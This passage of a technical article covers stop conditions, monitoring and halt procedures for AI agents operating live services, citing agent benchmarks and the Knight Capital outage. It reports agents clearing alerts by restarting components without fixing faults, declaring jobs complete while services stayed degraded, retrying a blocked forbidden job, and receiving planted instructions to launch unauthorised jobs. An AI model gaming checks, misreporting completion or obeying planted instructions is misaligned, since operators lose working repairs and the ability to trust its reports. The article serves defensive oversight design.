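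That is quicker than CUSUM's 1.2 seconds, but only if the damage starts straight away. The total keeps falling during healthy traffic. After an hour it is near −29,000, and a 1% failure rate would then take about 24 minutes to raise it to the threshold. This test is good for checking whether the latest change did immediate harm, while CUSUM is better for continuous monitoring. A team can run both, since they use the same scores, but must then count the false trips from both.

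When there is a control group, the test can compare the two groups directly. Lindon and colleagues used this approach at Netflix to check new versions of its apps on a small group of users. The test draws a band around each group's range of results, wide enough to contain the true values at every moment with high probability, and signals a fault once the bands no longer overlap. In two real cases, the test took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and 65 seconds to detect that videos were taking longer to start. Netflix's existing method would have taken at least 30 minutes in each case.

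The test compares the whole range of results, so it can detect a change that slows the slowest video starts without changing the average. It made no false detections in the 100 simulated comparisons where the ordinary tests did. However, with 10,000 observations and a 5% error rate, Lindon and colleagues' formulas give a band about twice as wide as that of a test used only once, so confirming a difference of the same size takes about four times as many observations.

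Their method can also end the test once it has shown that any difference is too small to matter. A tripwire could then allow the agent's next change, instead of waiting a fixed time. For counts of events, the test assumes that the rate stays steady. That is reasonable for a test of a few seconds, but less so for a rarely used device, whose test may run long enough for viewing habits to change with the time of day.

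Use at other companies suggests that these tests are practical at scale. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service from the software company Adobe that relies on them, and reports results from thousands of real experiments. The method in *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shortens such tests further by adjusting for differences between devices that the new software did not cause.

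### Choosing by cost

The methods show how much delay comes with a given rate of false trips. To choose a rate, a team has to put a price on both false trips and delay. SAS, a maker of statistical software, lists this "economic design" as one of three main ways to design a CUSUM. Of the other two, one starts from a target time between false alarms and the other from a target error probability.

Suppose a team has to decide how many bad readings in a row should halt an agent. The tripwire takes one reading a minute, and each reading on a healthy system has an independent 1% chance of being bad. A false trip costs $200 in an engineer's time and delayed work. Once a week, the agent makes a change that causes 5% of checkout requests to fail. Each extra failure costs the shop $1, which at its traffic comes to $2,970 for every minute the damage goes undetected.

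| Bad readings required | False trips per week | Weekly cost of false trips | Weekly cost of damage before the halt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 101 | $20,160 | $2,970 | $23,130 |
| Two | 1 | $200 | $5,940 | $6,140 |
| Three | 0.01 | $2 | $8,910 | $8,912 |

Two readings are best here. If a false trip cost only $20, one reading would be cheapest, at about $5,000 a week. If the agent made a harmful change once a year instead of once a week, three readings would be cheapest. The threshold should therefore be looser for an agent that rarely makes harmful changes, because a larger share of its halts are false.

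Fresher data would save more than any of these choices. With five-second readings, the ten-second fixed limit would cut the weekly damage to about $495 and almost never trip falsely.

Estimates of the harm from a false trip should include lost trust. Lindon and colleagues warn that developers stop trusting a test when they keep searching for faults that do not exist. A team that gets 101 false trips a week will probably switch the tripwire off, and it will then no longer limit the damage.

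The hardest number to find is how often the agent does harm. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud services, found four AI agent systems for operations whose developers reported production use. The developers of one, DualLane, reported a 7.1% rate of "agent-induced errors" after more than a year. That figure doesn't show how many of the errors damaged a service. The review also cautions that every production report comes from the company that built the agent. A team can start with a pessimistic guess, such as one harmful change a week, and revise it after a few months of its own records.

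### Stricter limits and warnings

The threshold can vary with the agent's task. It makes sense to halt on weaker evidence when the agent is charging customers' cards than when it is changing a setting. If risky work is rare, the stricter rule causes few false halts. Suppose the agent does ten risky jobs a day, each lasting a minute, and a single bad reading halts it during those jobs. With one reading a minute and a 1% chance that each is falsely bad, the stricter rule adds about one false halt every ten days. Applied all day, it would cause about 14 a day.

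Services can also have different limits. Google sorts requests into a few classes by importance, with an availability objective of 99.99% for critical ones such as logging in and 99% for background tasks that users hardly notice. If both use a burn rate of 14.4 over an hour, a total outage would trip the limit for critical requests in about five seconds and the limit for background tasks in almost nine minutes. Google strongly advises against tuning each service separately, because a system of 100 services would soon have more settings than anyone could manage. Agents raise the same problem, since a team could easily end up with a threshold for every combination of action and service.

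A warning level below the main threshold can pause new changes while evidence builds. This helps little on the busy checkout, because CUSUM goes from weak evidence to a halt in about a second. It helps more at one request a second, where a warning level that fires falsely no more than once a day on average needs an h of about 11.4. With 1% of requests failing, CUSUM reaches that level after about nine minutes and the main threshold after 14, so the pause prevents about 29 actions.

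A false pause can end on its own once the score returns to zero. On the quiet service, that takes about 24 minutes of healthy traffic, so the agent loses some time but keeps its place in the task. After a full halt, a person should decide whether the agent starts again.

### Agents that start on a failing system

A repair agent's tripwire has to test for worsening, and CUSUM is easy to adapt for this. If 20% of checkout requests are failing when the agent starts, the team can set the healthy rate to 20% and the damaged rate to 25%. Each failure then adds 0.22 to the sum, and each success subtracts 0.065. With h at 24.2, a rise to 25% trips the tripwire after about 3,300 requests, or 3.3 seconds.

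The same rule can interrupt a good repair. If restarting servers raises the failure rate from 20% to 40% for half a minute, the rule fires within half a second.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of repair agents that judges a repair only once it is complete. The system measures severity as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. It records the severity before a repair, lets the agent run up to 20 commands, and measures again. The repair stands unless the severity has increased, in which case the system undoes all of it.

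In one example, the agent shuts down a service to upgrade it, which raises the severity from 15 to 22. The upgrade then lowers it to 11. A tripwire that reacted to the first rise would have stopped a successful repair. In another example, the agent installs a faulty version, the severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the system restores the original state.

Each repair has to leave the system no worse than it was just before that repair. If the agent cuts the checkout failure rate from 20% to 5% and its next change raises it to 15%, *STRATUS* compares the 15% with the 5% and undoes the change. A comparison with the starting rate of 20% would show an improvement.

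Chen and colleagues tested the approach on 13 simulated failures with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The agents fixed nine when they could undo a failed repair and try again, three when they could retry without undoing the failed repair, and two when they had only one attempt. The test is small and the model is old, but the gap is a good reason to reverse a failed repair rather than just stop it.

Judging only at the end leaves the number of commands as the only limit on the damage in between. At one command every 10 seconds, 20 commands take 200 seconds. If a repair raised checkout failures from 20% to 100% for that whole time, 160,000 more requests would fail before the system undid it. The weighted sum can also hide harm, because clearing two alerts may offset the loss of a healthy machine.

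A tripwire for repair agents can reduce the first problem by setting a ceiling on disruption during the repair. For the checkout, the team might allow a failure rate of up to 50% for up to a minute and halt the agent as soon as either limit is exceeded. If the repair caused a total outage, the tripwire would halt the agent within seconds, but a half-minute restart with a 40% failure rate could finish. The right ceiling depends on the repair, so the agent should have to state before it begins how much disruption it expects, and the platform should reject any figure above a maximum set by the team.

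## Damage that shows late or not at all

Damage can fail to reach a stop condition's metric in time for three quite different reasons.

Measurements can show damage late. Suppose an agent edits the payment code and the shop starts charging 1% of customers twice. Those customers lose money immediately, but every request succeeds, so the shop may not find out until people read their card statements weeks later. Better measurement solves this problem. For example, an hourly job that compares charges with orders would find the double charges within the hour.

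The damage itself can come late. If the agent releases a version of the checkout that slowly uses up memory, nothing goes wrong for hours. Fresher error data doesn't help, because there are no errors to count yet.

Parts of a system that still work can hide damage to other parts. If one of the two copies of a shop's database stops, the other answers every request and customers notice nothing. But if that copy fails too, the shop goes down.

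### Hours between the action and the harm

A program with a memory leak keeps taking up memory without releasing it. Suppose each checkout server has 4,000 megabytes free and the new software version deployed by the agent leaks 500 megabytes an hour. The servers run normally for eight hours and then crash at about the same time, because they all started leaking together.

Caches can also delay the damage, because they store a copy of an answer and reuse it for a set time. If the agent deletes the record that holds the payment provider's network address, servers with a one-hour cache keep taking payments until their copies expire, up to an hour later. Payments then stop, even though nobody has recently changed anything relevant.

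Damage stays hidden longest in things that nobody uses day to day, such as backups. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in one personal-assistant agent system, including a backup that failed for 60 days. The operating system was blocking scheduled jobs from accessing the backup disk. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, and their empty results were mistaken for normal ones. A regular test restore, like the one Grigorev now runs every night, would have revealed the problem.

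An agent may take many more actions before late damage appears. The checkout agent's pace of one action every 10 seconds is only slightly faster than that of Chen and colleagues' repair agents, which averaged one step every 15 seconds on ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations tasks. Most steps don't change the system, though. In *SREGym*, about 5% to 12% of the agents' tool calls were commands that changed it.

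| Damage appears after | Agent's steps in the meantime | Changes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 hour (expired cache) | 360 | 18 to 43 |
| 8 hours (memory leak) | 2,880 | 144 to 346 |
| 60 days (failed backup) | 518,400 | about 26,000 to 62,000 |

When the leaking servers crash, the tripwire stops the agent during an unrelated job, and engineers have to find the bad release among a few hundred changes.

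### Working out which change did it

A change log lets engineers search for the change that caused the damage. For every change, the platform records the time, the agent's identity, the item changed, and its old and new values. If the agent made 200 changes in eight hours and only three of them reached every checkout server, engineers can investigate those three first.

Without such a log, they have little evidence except timing, which is weak when several things are wrong at once. *SRE-Marathon* keeps about six faults active at a time. In its three test applications, 39%, 76% and 47% of alerts were compatible with more than one active fault.

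A benchmark can test whether an agent made things worse by running the same faults again without it. In *SRE-Marathon*, seven of the 19 combinations of method and model left users with more degraded service than taking no action, and the worst left them with about 50% more. A team running a live system can't repeat the same events without the agent, so it has to rely on its records.

A log of an agent's changes may not reveal their effects. In one of Wu's incidents, the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which it was using as a notepad. The surrounding software treated any text in that file as an instruction to answer with a short acknowledgement, which it then stripped from outgoing messages. Users got no replies for 13 hours, though the cause would have looked harmless in a change log.

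A waiting period makes attribution easier. After each change, the platform blocks further changes for a set time but lets the agent keep reading data. If damage appears during the wait, only one recent change could have caused it. Waiting slows the agent more when its changes would otherwise come close together, as they tend to. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 repair tasks in live applications. The agents made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes and the rest almost immediately afterwards.

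A shorter wait between changes makes sense during an outage. Ten changes take 90 seconds if they are 10 seconds apart, nine minutes if they are one minute apart, and an hour and a half if they are ten minutes apart. If the agent is repairing a checkout that fails 5% of requests, and only the tenth change fixes it, waiting one minute between changes instead of 10 seconds causes about 22,000 more failed requests.

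The platform has to enforce the wait, because an agent may otherwise keep making changes during it. In the trials where Fu and colleagues' agents had made every correct change, 70% passed if the agent then left the system alone, compared with 53% if it made further changes. Harder tasks might account for some of that gap, but even within individual tasks, agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct change usually did better than those that continued for five minutes or more.

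A team can watch the trend in memory use for signs of a leak, since it can't wait eight hours between changes. If memory use normally varies by 100 megabytes, a leak of 500 megabytes an hour should stand out within the first hour, leaving seven hours to act. Caching delays are even simpler to deal with, because the team can cut the cache's lifetime to one minute before the agent edits the record. A mistake then shows up after one minute instead of an hour.

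### Damage that working parts hide

A "gray failure" is a fault that some observers can detect and others cannot. AWS's *Gray failures* calls this "differential observability". *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a server that answers network pings and returns a success code from its health page while one of its processor cores is faulty. The monitoring system reports the server as healthy while the application using it gets very slow responses.

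One way to find such faults is to measure from more places. *Hybrid Monitoring for Early Fault Detection in Cloud-Native 5G Systems* (2026) describes a system that detects network delays between machines within 2 to 10 seconds. Standard checks of whether a program is running miss these delays. The number of probes grows with the square of the number of machines, from 45 pairs for 10 machines to almost 500,000 for 1,000, so a large company would have to probe only a sample of pairs.

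Gray failures can also build up behind protections that are working as designed. Retries are the clearest case. Suppose the checkout calls an address-lookup service and tries up to three more times if a call fails. If each attempt fails independently, the numbers are:

| Share of lookup attempts that fail | Share of checkout requests that fail as a result | Lookup attempts per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
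| 1% | 0.000001% | 101 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 111 |
| 20% | 0.16% | 125 |
| 50% | 6.25% | 188 |

If an agent's change makes 10% of lookups fail, the checkout's error rate rises from 0.05% to 0.06%, which no sensible threshold would catch, but retries rise from almost none to 111 a second.

A fallback, a simpler method that takes over when the main one fails, hides damage in the same way. One of Wu's components looked for a settings file in three wrong places, then ran without it for five days. It logged the problem, but nobody read the entry.

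Spare servers hide damage until they run out. Say the checkout has 12 servers that can each handle 150 requests a second. Seven are enough for the daytime load of 1,000 requests a second, and ten are enough for the evening peak of 1,400. If an agent's change disables one server every hour, starting at 1 p.m., seven are left at 5 p.m. and the error rate is still normal. But those seven can handle only 1,050 of the 1,400 requests a second that arrive at the evening peak. A count of healthy servers would have shown the problem at 1 p.m.

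A tripwire can therefore watch the safety margin directly:

| Measure | Sign of a shrinking margin | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Retries per 100 requests | A rise from almost none to 11 | A brief network fault |
| Share of answers that come from a fallback | A rise above its usual level | Planned work on the main source |
| Healthy servers beyond the number needed at peak | A fall from two to one | Routine maintenance |
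| Restarts per server per day | A steady rise | A busy week of releases |
| Time since the last successful test restore | More than a day | A fault in the test job |

A bad reading on any of these measures can have an innocent explanation, so a single one should only put the agent on hold, as with other machine metrics. The server count should be compared with the number needed at peak, because a count too low for peak can still look safe when traffic is light.

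People can detect silent failures surprisingly well by reading the system's output. Wu estimates that a person reading the messages the system sent found about 70% of its silent failures, while more than 4,000 automated tests found almost none. The comparison is partly circular, because a failure caught by a test would not have counted as silent. The system is also small enough for one person to read much of its output. That would be impossible at the checkout, but a person could still place a few orders a week and check what arrives.

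### Failures that continue after their cause has gone

Stopping the agent prevents new harmful actions, but some failures continue without them. A metastable failure, for example, is an overload that sustains itself after its original trigger has ended. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for these failures, based on years of experience operating large services.

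In this framework, a trigger starts an overload and a feedback loop sustains it. A service in a stable state recovers from a temporary overload on its own. A service in a vulnerable state can handle its normal load, but a large enough trigger can push it into an overload it cannot escape. Companies run services in the vulnerable state on purpose because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000 a second. If an agent clears the cache at that load, which is a routine operation, the database gets ten times as many requests as it can answer.

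*SREGym* includes a scenario in which retries sustain the failure. A hotel-booking application receives 3,000 requests a second. Its services wait only 50 milliseconds for each other's answers and retry up to 30 times. A brief processor overload then sets off the following loop:

1. The overload slows answers to more than 50 milliseconds.
2. The calling services give up and try again, so one request can become 31 attempts. At 3,000 requests a second, that is up to 93,000 attempts a second.
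3. The attempts form a queue. If the application can process 4,000 a second, a queue of just 200 takes 50 milliseconds to clear, and every attempt behind it arrives too late.
4. The overload ends, but the application is still working through attempts that the callers have abandoned. Those callers keep retrying, so the queue never gets shorter.

The 4,000 is an assumed figure. On that assumption, with 31 attempts per request, new traffic would have to fall below about 129 requests a second for the queue to drain. The same application handled 3,000 a second comfortably before the overload.

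Suppose an agent caused the overload with a heavy command that would have run for 20 seconds, and a tripwire halted the agent after five. About 15,000 requests would fail before the halt. If the loop had already started, another 3,000 would fail every second even with the agent switched off, or about 43 million over four hours.

Reversing the agent's changes may not help either. The heavy command left nothing to reverse. Even if the agent had also raised the retry limit from 3 to 30, restoring the old limit would still allow 12,000 attempts a second, three times what the application can process. Switching retries off would cut traffic to 3,000 attempts a second, allowing the queue to clear.

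A fast halt can still prevent the loop from starting. Huang and colleagues found that whether a service enters the loop depends on how vulnerable it is and on the size and duration of the trigger. A service may recover from the queue left by five seconds of overload but not from the queue left by 20 seconds.

Metastable failures are a common cause of long outages. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations, none of which involved AI agents. The 22 failures include at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade. Where the duration was known, it was most often between four and ten hours. Engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration change, were a trigger in about 45% of the failures, and retries sustained more than half. In April 2011, a network configuration change at AWS led to an outage of almost 67 hours. Companies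 mostly publish reports on serious incidents, so shorter metastable failures are probably under-represented.

Engineers ended more than half of the failures by shedding load, which means turning away or slowing down some requests until the service recovers. A tripwire could do this as a second step. If the error rate hasn't started to fall 30 seconds after the halt, the platform could switch off retries and reject a share of new requests. Rejecting requests deliberately fails some customers, so this step needs its own threshold. The team should also decide in advance which requests to reject first.

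It is better to keep a service out of the vulnerable state when an agent is about to do something risky. Brooker (2021) quotes Bronson and colleagues' view that the feedback loop is the root cause, because many different triggers can start the same failure. A limit on total retries would weaken the loop whatever the agent did. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulations to predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable. A platform could use such a prediction to postpone an agent's heavy jobs until traffic is lower.

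Repair agents struggle with metastable failures. In *SREGym*, no agent identified both interacting causes in any metastable scenario. Some still ended the failure by correcting a bad setting and restarting the affected services, which cleared the excess traffic.

### Wrong data from healthy services

An agent that works on data can do serious damage while every service stays fast and available. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) gives the example of a filter that drops 95% of a table's rows without causing an error. The next step receives the smaller table and processes it normally.

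Khurana's system builds data-processing programs with AI agents and monitors them with fixed rules. The rules check for sudden jumps in the row count or the share of empty values, and can pause or stop the work without calling a language model. The system also tries new code on 10 rows, then 100, then 1,000, before running it on the full dataset. A small sample can reveal a filter that drops almost every row, but a fault that affects one row in 10,000 will probably not appear until the full run.

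A faulty join is harder to catch. A join matches the rows of two tables, such as orders and customers. Suppose an agent joins 100,000 orders worth $5 million to a customer table in which some customers appear twice. The result has 102,000 rows and shows sales of $5.1 million. The number of orders varies by far more than 2% from day to day, so a comparison with yesterday's count would miss the fault. The check should compare the number of orders going into the join with the number of rows coming out.

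Two faults can also cancel out. If the join duplicates 2,000 of 100,000 orders and loses another 2,000, the row count is still right, but a count of distinct order numbers would show only 98,000. The team can also compare totals that must match, such as the value of all orders and the amount the payment provider collected. This check would miss the fault only if the lost and duplicated orders had the same total value.

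Planted test records let a team check for damage without a second source to compare against. The team adds made-up orders with known contents and checks that they come out correctly at the other end. If a fault loses 2% of orders at random, ten planted orders have an 18% chance of revealing it, and 100 have an 87% chance. The warehouse and the accounts have to ignore these orders, and the rule that excludes them can also fail.

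Language models add a further risk because they can turn broken data into convincing text. In one of Wu's incidents, a malformed character made a request fail, and a logging mistake stored the error messages where notes belonged. A language model then summarised the messages as an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There was no crisis, but the system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest. A rule that rejected notes containing error codes would have stopped it.

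Checks on data can fail silently too. Wu found 67 checks that had passed for months because they ran empty code. The fault was discovered when someone deliberately broke a rule and the new check for that rule didn't detect the violation.

These checks usually run once per batch, so they reveal damage later than an error rate does. This lag matters less if the agent writes its results to a separate table and the platform publishes them only after the checks pass. Everyone who needs the data then has to wait for it, which may rule this out for live stock levels but hardly matters for a nightly report.

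### Alerts that clear without a repair

A signal can also improve when nothing has been fixed. ITBench counts a repair as successful when the alert clears. Chen and colleagues noticed that in eight of its 18 repair problems, restarting the affected component removed the fault the benchmark had introduced, so their agents could succeed by restarting failing components one after another. *SREGym* points out that a simple restart loop could pass all eight without diagnosing the problem. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work on real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

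A restart also frees the leaked memory, but it doesn't fix the leak. If an agent restarts each checkout server every seven hours, the servers never reach the eight-hour crash and the dashboard stays green. If a later release doubles the rate of the leak, the servers will start crashing after four hours. Operators could detect the problem before then from the number of restarts, but not from the error rate.

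An agent can develop this habit without intending to deceive. Suppose a restart takes one minute and clears 80% of alerts, while a proper diagnosis takes 20 minutes and fixes 60% of faults. Restarting clears 48 alerts per hour, and diagnosis clears 1.8. Training that rewards cleared alerts will strengthen the habit, and a manager who compares agents by their dashboards will choose the one that restarts most. Even an agent with no such training has little reason to keep working once the alert it was told to clear has gone.

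Fu and colleagues found that agents using much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also stopped too early. In 756 of 1,948 failed trials, the agent declared the job complete while the service was still outside its normal limits. In 782, including some of the same trials, the agent's change was in place at the end but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. Giving the models more time to reason raised the pass rate across eight models only from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

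The remedy is to run checks that the agent cannot see and that don't count towards its score. *Incident-Arena* does this after the agent has stopped. It sends fresh traffic for three minutes and measures errors, latency and successful requests. It also restarts the affected service or repeats the trigger, and checks that the setting is still right, that protected data is intact, and that the agent changed nothing outside its task. An agent that empties a queue to silence an alert fails, because the messages in the queue are gone.

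A live service can use most of these checks. Restarting one of the 12 checkout servers after a repair causes little disruption and shows whether the repair lasts. The data checks can run at the same time. Nobody should show the agent the detailed results or use them to train or rank it, because the agent would then have the same incentive to satisfy the new checks as it had to clear the alert. This rule is hard to keep, because a team that learns an agent's repairs don't last will want to use that information. One option is to keep some checks permanently out of training and ranking, and to replace any that become part of the agent's score.

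Even hidden checks can end too soon. Three minutes of traffic would not reveal a leak that takes eight hours to crash a server, so a team should repeat the checks the next day and treat the repair as unfinished until they pass.

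## Halting the agent and undoing its changes

When a stop condition fires, the agent may be halfway through a job, with requests in progress and changes that nobody has reviewed. The platform has to stop it quickly, but a careless stop can do more damage than the agent did. Undoing the agent's changes is a separate and sometimes risky decision. Much of the evidence on stopping agents and undoing their changes comes from tests on agents, though several of these tests are small and some developers tested their own systems. The clearest example of a repair that spread the damage comes from ordinary trading software in 2012.

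### The order of a halt

A halt has five steps:

1. A gate outside the agent refuses its new actions.
2. The platform settles the operations already under way.
3. The platform withdraws the agent's credentials.
4. The platform saves the record of what the agent did.
5. The platform calls a person.

The gate comes first because it works at once and doesn't need the agent's cooperation. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a gate that checks every job an agent tries to launch against a written policy and blocks any launch command it cannot fully parse. Metere works for Enclawed, the company that makes the system. In the tests, 16 agents running on a small open-weight model each had to launch a physics simulation, and some received planted instructions to launch other jobs. Over five runs, the gate blocked all 24 planted launches and allowed all 108 legitimate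 ones. One agent tried a forbidden job again after the first attempt was blocked, so a gate has to keep blocking repeated attempts. During a halt, the gate can use a much simpler policy that blocks everything except reads.

Operations need a deadline to settle, because some commands never finish. In one of Metere's early runs, two agents left commands waiting for input, which kept the agents running for 16 and 24 minutes. Chen and colleagues found that 10.5% of the commands from their GPT-4o repair agents would have hung if a filter had not blocked them.

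Withdrawing credentials is the third step because an operation may need them to finish. If the agent could get around the gate, for example with a token it found in a file, the platform should withdraw the credentials immediately, even though some operations will stop partway.

The log is worth protecting because it is often what lets people recover. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, graded 128 publicly documented cases of people using an agent system's recovery features in real work. Saved logs led to a full recovery in 7 of 25 cases and never failed outright. Resuming from a saved checkpoint led to a full recovery in 1 of 27. These are not success rates, because most of the cases rest on bug reports, which people file when something breaks. Still, before anyone restarts the agent, the platform should copy the log to another machine, along with the old value of every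 setting the agent changed.

The page to an engineer can go out as soon as the gate closes. A second message should list the agent's recent changes and any operation whose outcome is unknown.

### Killing, revoking and letting permissions lapse

A platform can kill the agent's process, revoke its credentials, or give it only short permissions and stop renewing them.

| Method | What it stops | What may continue |
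|---|---|---|
| Killing the process | The agent and the programs it runs on that machine | Jobs on other servers, and requests it has already sent |
| Revoking credentials | New requests that use those credentials, from any machine | Requests that a system has already accepted, and anything the agent can do with other credentials |
| Letting permissions lapse | Everything that checks for a current permission, even if the halt signal gets lost | Any action until the permission runs out |

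Killing processes is the fastest way to halt an agent. When Metere's system shut out one agent, the agent's simulation was gone within 58 milliseconds. But the agent's own process may not be the one doing the damage. In an early version of the system, stop signals reached the agents but not the simulations they had launched, because the launcher ran those in a separate session. The current version finds everything the agent has started, pauses it all, looks again for anything new, and then kills it all. Even this may not stop a long database command, because a database can keep running the command after the program that sent it has been killed.

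Revoking an agent's credentials works wherever the agent is running, but it tends to be slower because some systems check a credential once and then accept it until it expires.

An agent can instead be given short permissions, so that it stops unless they are renewed. Metere calls these permissions leases and sets them to ten seconds. A supervisor, a small program that runs alongside each agent, requests a new lease every second, and at least three of four coordinating programs must approve it. When Metere killed two of the four, the supervisors could not renew their leases, and all 16 agents and the simulations then running paused 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later. They paused before the ten seconds were up because each supervisor counts from when it sent its last successful request and subtracts a safety margin. The agents resumed about two seconds after the coordinating programs restarted.

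At the checkout's rate of harm, about 390 more requests would fail in 7.9 seconds, and the agent might take one more action. A direct halt signal is much faster, so a lapsing permission is best as a backup for when the signal doesn't get through. A lapsing permission also stops healthy agents when the coordinators have a fault. A 60-second permission would let agents keep working through a coordinator outage of almost a minute, but almost 3,000 extra requests could fail if a halt signal got lost.

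Metere's system pauses an agent when its lease lapses and kills it when its security hardware reports tampering. Pausing keeps the agent's memory intact, which suits a brief loss of contact. Pausing is less suitable when the agent is changing a database, because the paused agent can hold a lock that customers' requests are waiting for.

### Requests with no answer

A halt can cut an agent off after it sends a request but before it receives the reply. Suppose the agent was renewing a subscription for $1,200. The payment provider may have taken the money or may never have received the request, and the agent's log looks the same in both cases. If an engineer or a new agent tries again, the customer may pay twice.

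*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle lost confirmations. It ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with the confirmation dropped after the change had gone through. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When a normal run succeeded, the matching disrupted run succeeded only 46.7% of the time. When agents simply retried, they repeated an outside effect, such as a charge, in 53.3% of trials. Newer commercial models also did worse at recovery than at the original tasks.

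The standard protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. If the same key arrives twice, the server can detect that it has already done the work. In tests of 12 workflows, keys eliminated duplicates in the three whose servers tracked them. Three others avoided duplicates for other reasons; in one, the database rejected a repeated migration. In five of the remaining six, every retry produced a duplicate, even with a key attached. Overall, keys reduced the share of trials with duplicates only from 53.3% to 45.4%.

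A platform should therefore check whether a service honours keys before letting an agent use it. After a halt, the platform should mark each unanswered request as unknown, and somebody should find out what happened before anyone resends it. For the subscription, that means asking the payment provider whether the charge exists.

Keys protect single requests. When Sah and colleagues interrupted a change with several parts, simple retries, keys and a local log of the agent's actions all failed badly.

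### Stopping halfway through a migration

A database migration changes how a system stores its data. Suppose an agent takes 100 seconds to convert a million customers' addresses to a new format, in random order. The current checkout cannot read the new format, so a growing share of customers get errors until the conversion ends and the platform switches to a new version. The team expected the conversion to run at night, but the agent starts it at midday, and the tripwire fires after 60 seconds.

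| What the platform does | Further failed requests |
|---|---|
| Lets the conversion finish, then switches to the new version | 32,000 |
| Reverses the conversion at the same speed | 18,000 |
| Stops the conversion and waits ten minutes for an engineer | 360,000 |

Stopping is by far the worst choice, because 60% of customers cannot order until the engineer has fixed the data. Reversing is best in the first 71 seconds, and after that finishing is quicker. Reversing and finishing both depend on a program that someone has already tested. If nobody has tested the reverse conversion, finishing may be safer even at 60 seconds.

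A better plan lets the platform stop the migration at any moment. The team first releases a version of the checkout that reads both formats, then converts the addresses, and removes support for the old format a few days later. Stopping halfway through the conversion then does no harm, because the checkout can read every address.

With the new checkout, every moment of the conversion is a safe stopping point. This means the service works, nobody has to do anything more to keep it working, and the team knows how to go back. Some jobs have unsafe stretches between such points. Before starting such a job, the agent should declare where the safe points are, how long each stretch should take, and whether to finish or reverse a stretch if a halt interrupts it. The platform can then let the stretch in progress continue after the gate has closed, up to a time limit.

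Once the agent has stopped, the platform has to finish or reverse its incomplete changes. The database can handle some of them. PostgreSQL, for example, can roll back an open transaction. For jobs that span several systems, the platform needs its own log. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a program that carries out repairs for agents and records the start of each repair, each completed action and the outcome. If the program crashes, it reads the log on restart and completes or reverses any unfinished repair.

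Under Metere's system, a simulation can check whether it still has permission before it takes an irreversible step, such as writing out its results. If it no longer has permission, it can stop before the step instead of halfway through it.

### Knight Capital's attempted fix

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its trading software ran out of control for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, traces the failure to one of eight servers. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

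The eight servers ran a router that broke up customers' orders and sent the pieces to stock exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on them, but a technician missed one server. The new code reused a flag (a marker on incoming orders) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, the firm moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting the function.

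On 1 August, orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it could no longer detect that the orders were complete.

Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, so those servers also began running Power Peg. By the end, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

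The SEC doesn't say when Knight removed the new code, so it isn't clear how much of the loss the removal caused. Going back to the previous version is a standard and usually good response to a bad release. It failed at Knight because the old code was safe only with the old orders, which the staff couldn't restore.

Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading whatever the cause. If the loss built up evenly, each minute cost about $10 million. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Senior staff could see a large position building when the market opened, but the monitoring tool they used could not block orders, sent no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits the position was breaking. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight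 had not connected that limit to any control that could stop trading.

Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group did have an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when their results passed a set limit. Knight's systems also sent staff a warning before the market opened, in 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

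### Stopping one agent or all of them

If every change is labeled with the agent that made it, the platform can often identify which agent to stop. When several agents have changed the same system, it may have to guess. Suppose 20 agents can change the checkout, and halting a healthy one costs $200 in delayed work and an engineer's time. Halting all 20 costs $3,800 more than halting only the right one. The harm at the checkout costs $2,970 a minute, so a wrong guess that takes more than 77 seconds to correct costs more than the extra $3,800.

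A sensible default is to halt every agent that can change the damaged system and leave the others running. If the damage is still growing a minute later, the platform can halt the rest with a single switch, like the safety lever in AWS's fault-injection service. Agents that use the same model and instructions may make the same mistake, so a fault in one is a reason to check the others.

Stopping a single agent is easier when the agents work independently. When Metere's system shut out one of 16 agents, the other 15 kept running. When it shut out one of 16 linked processes in a single simulation, the whole simulation stopped, because each process needed results from the others.

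### Restarting

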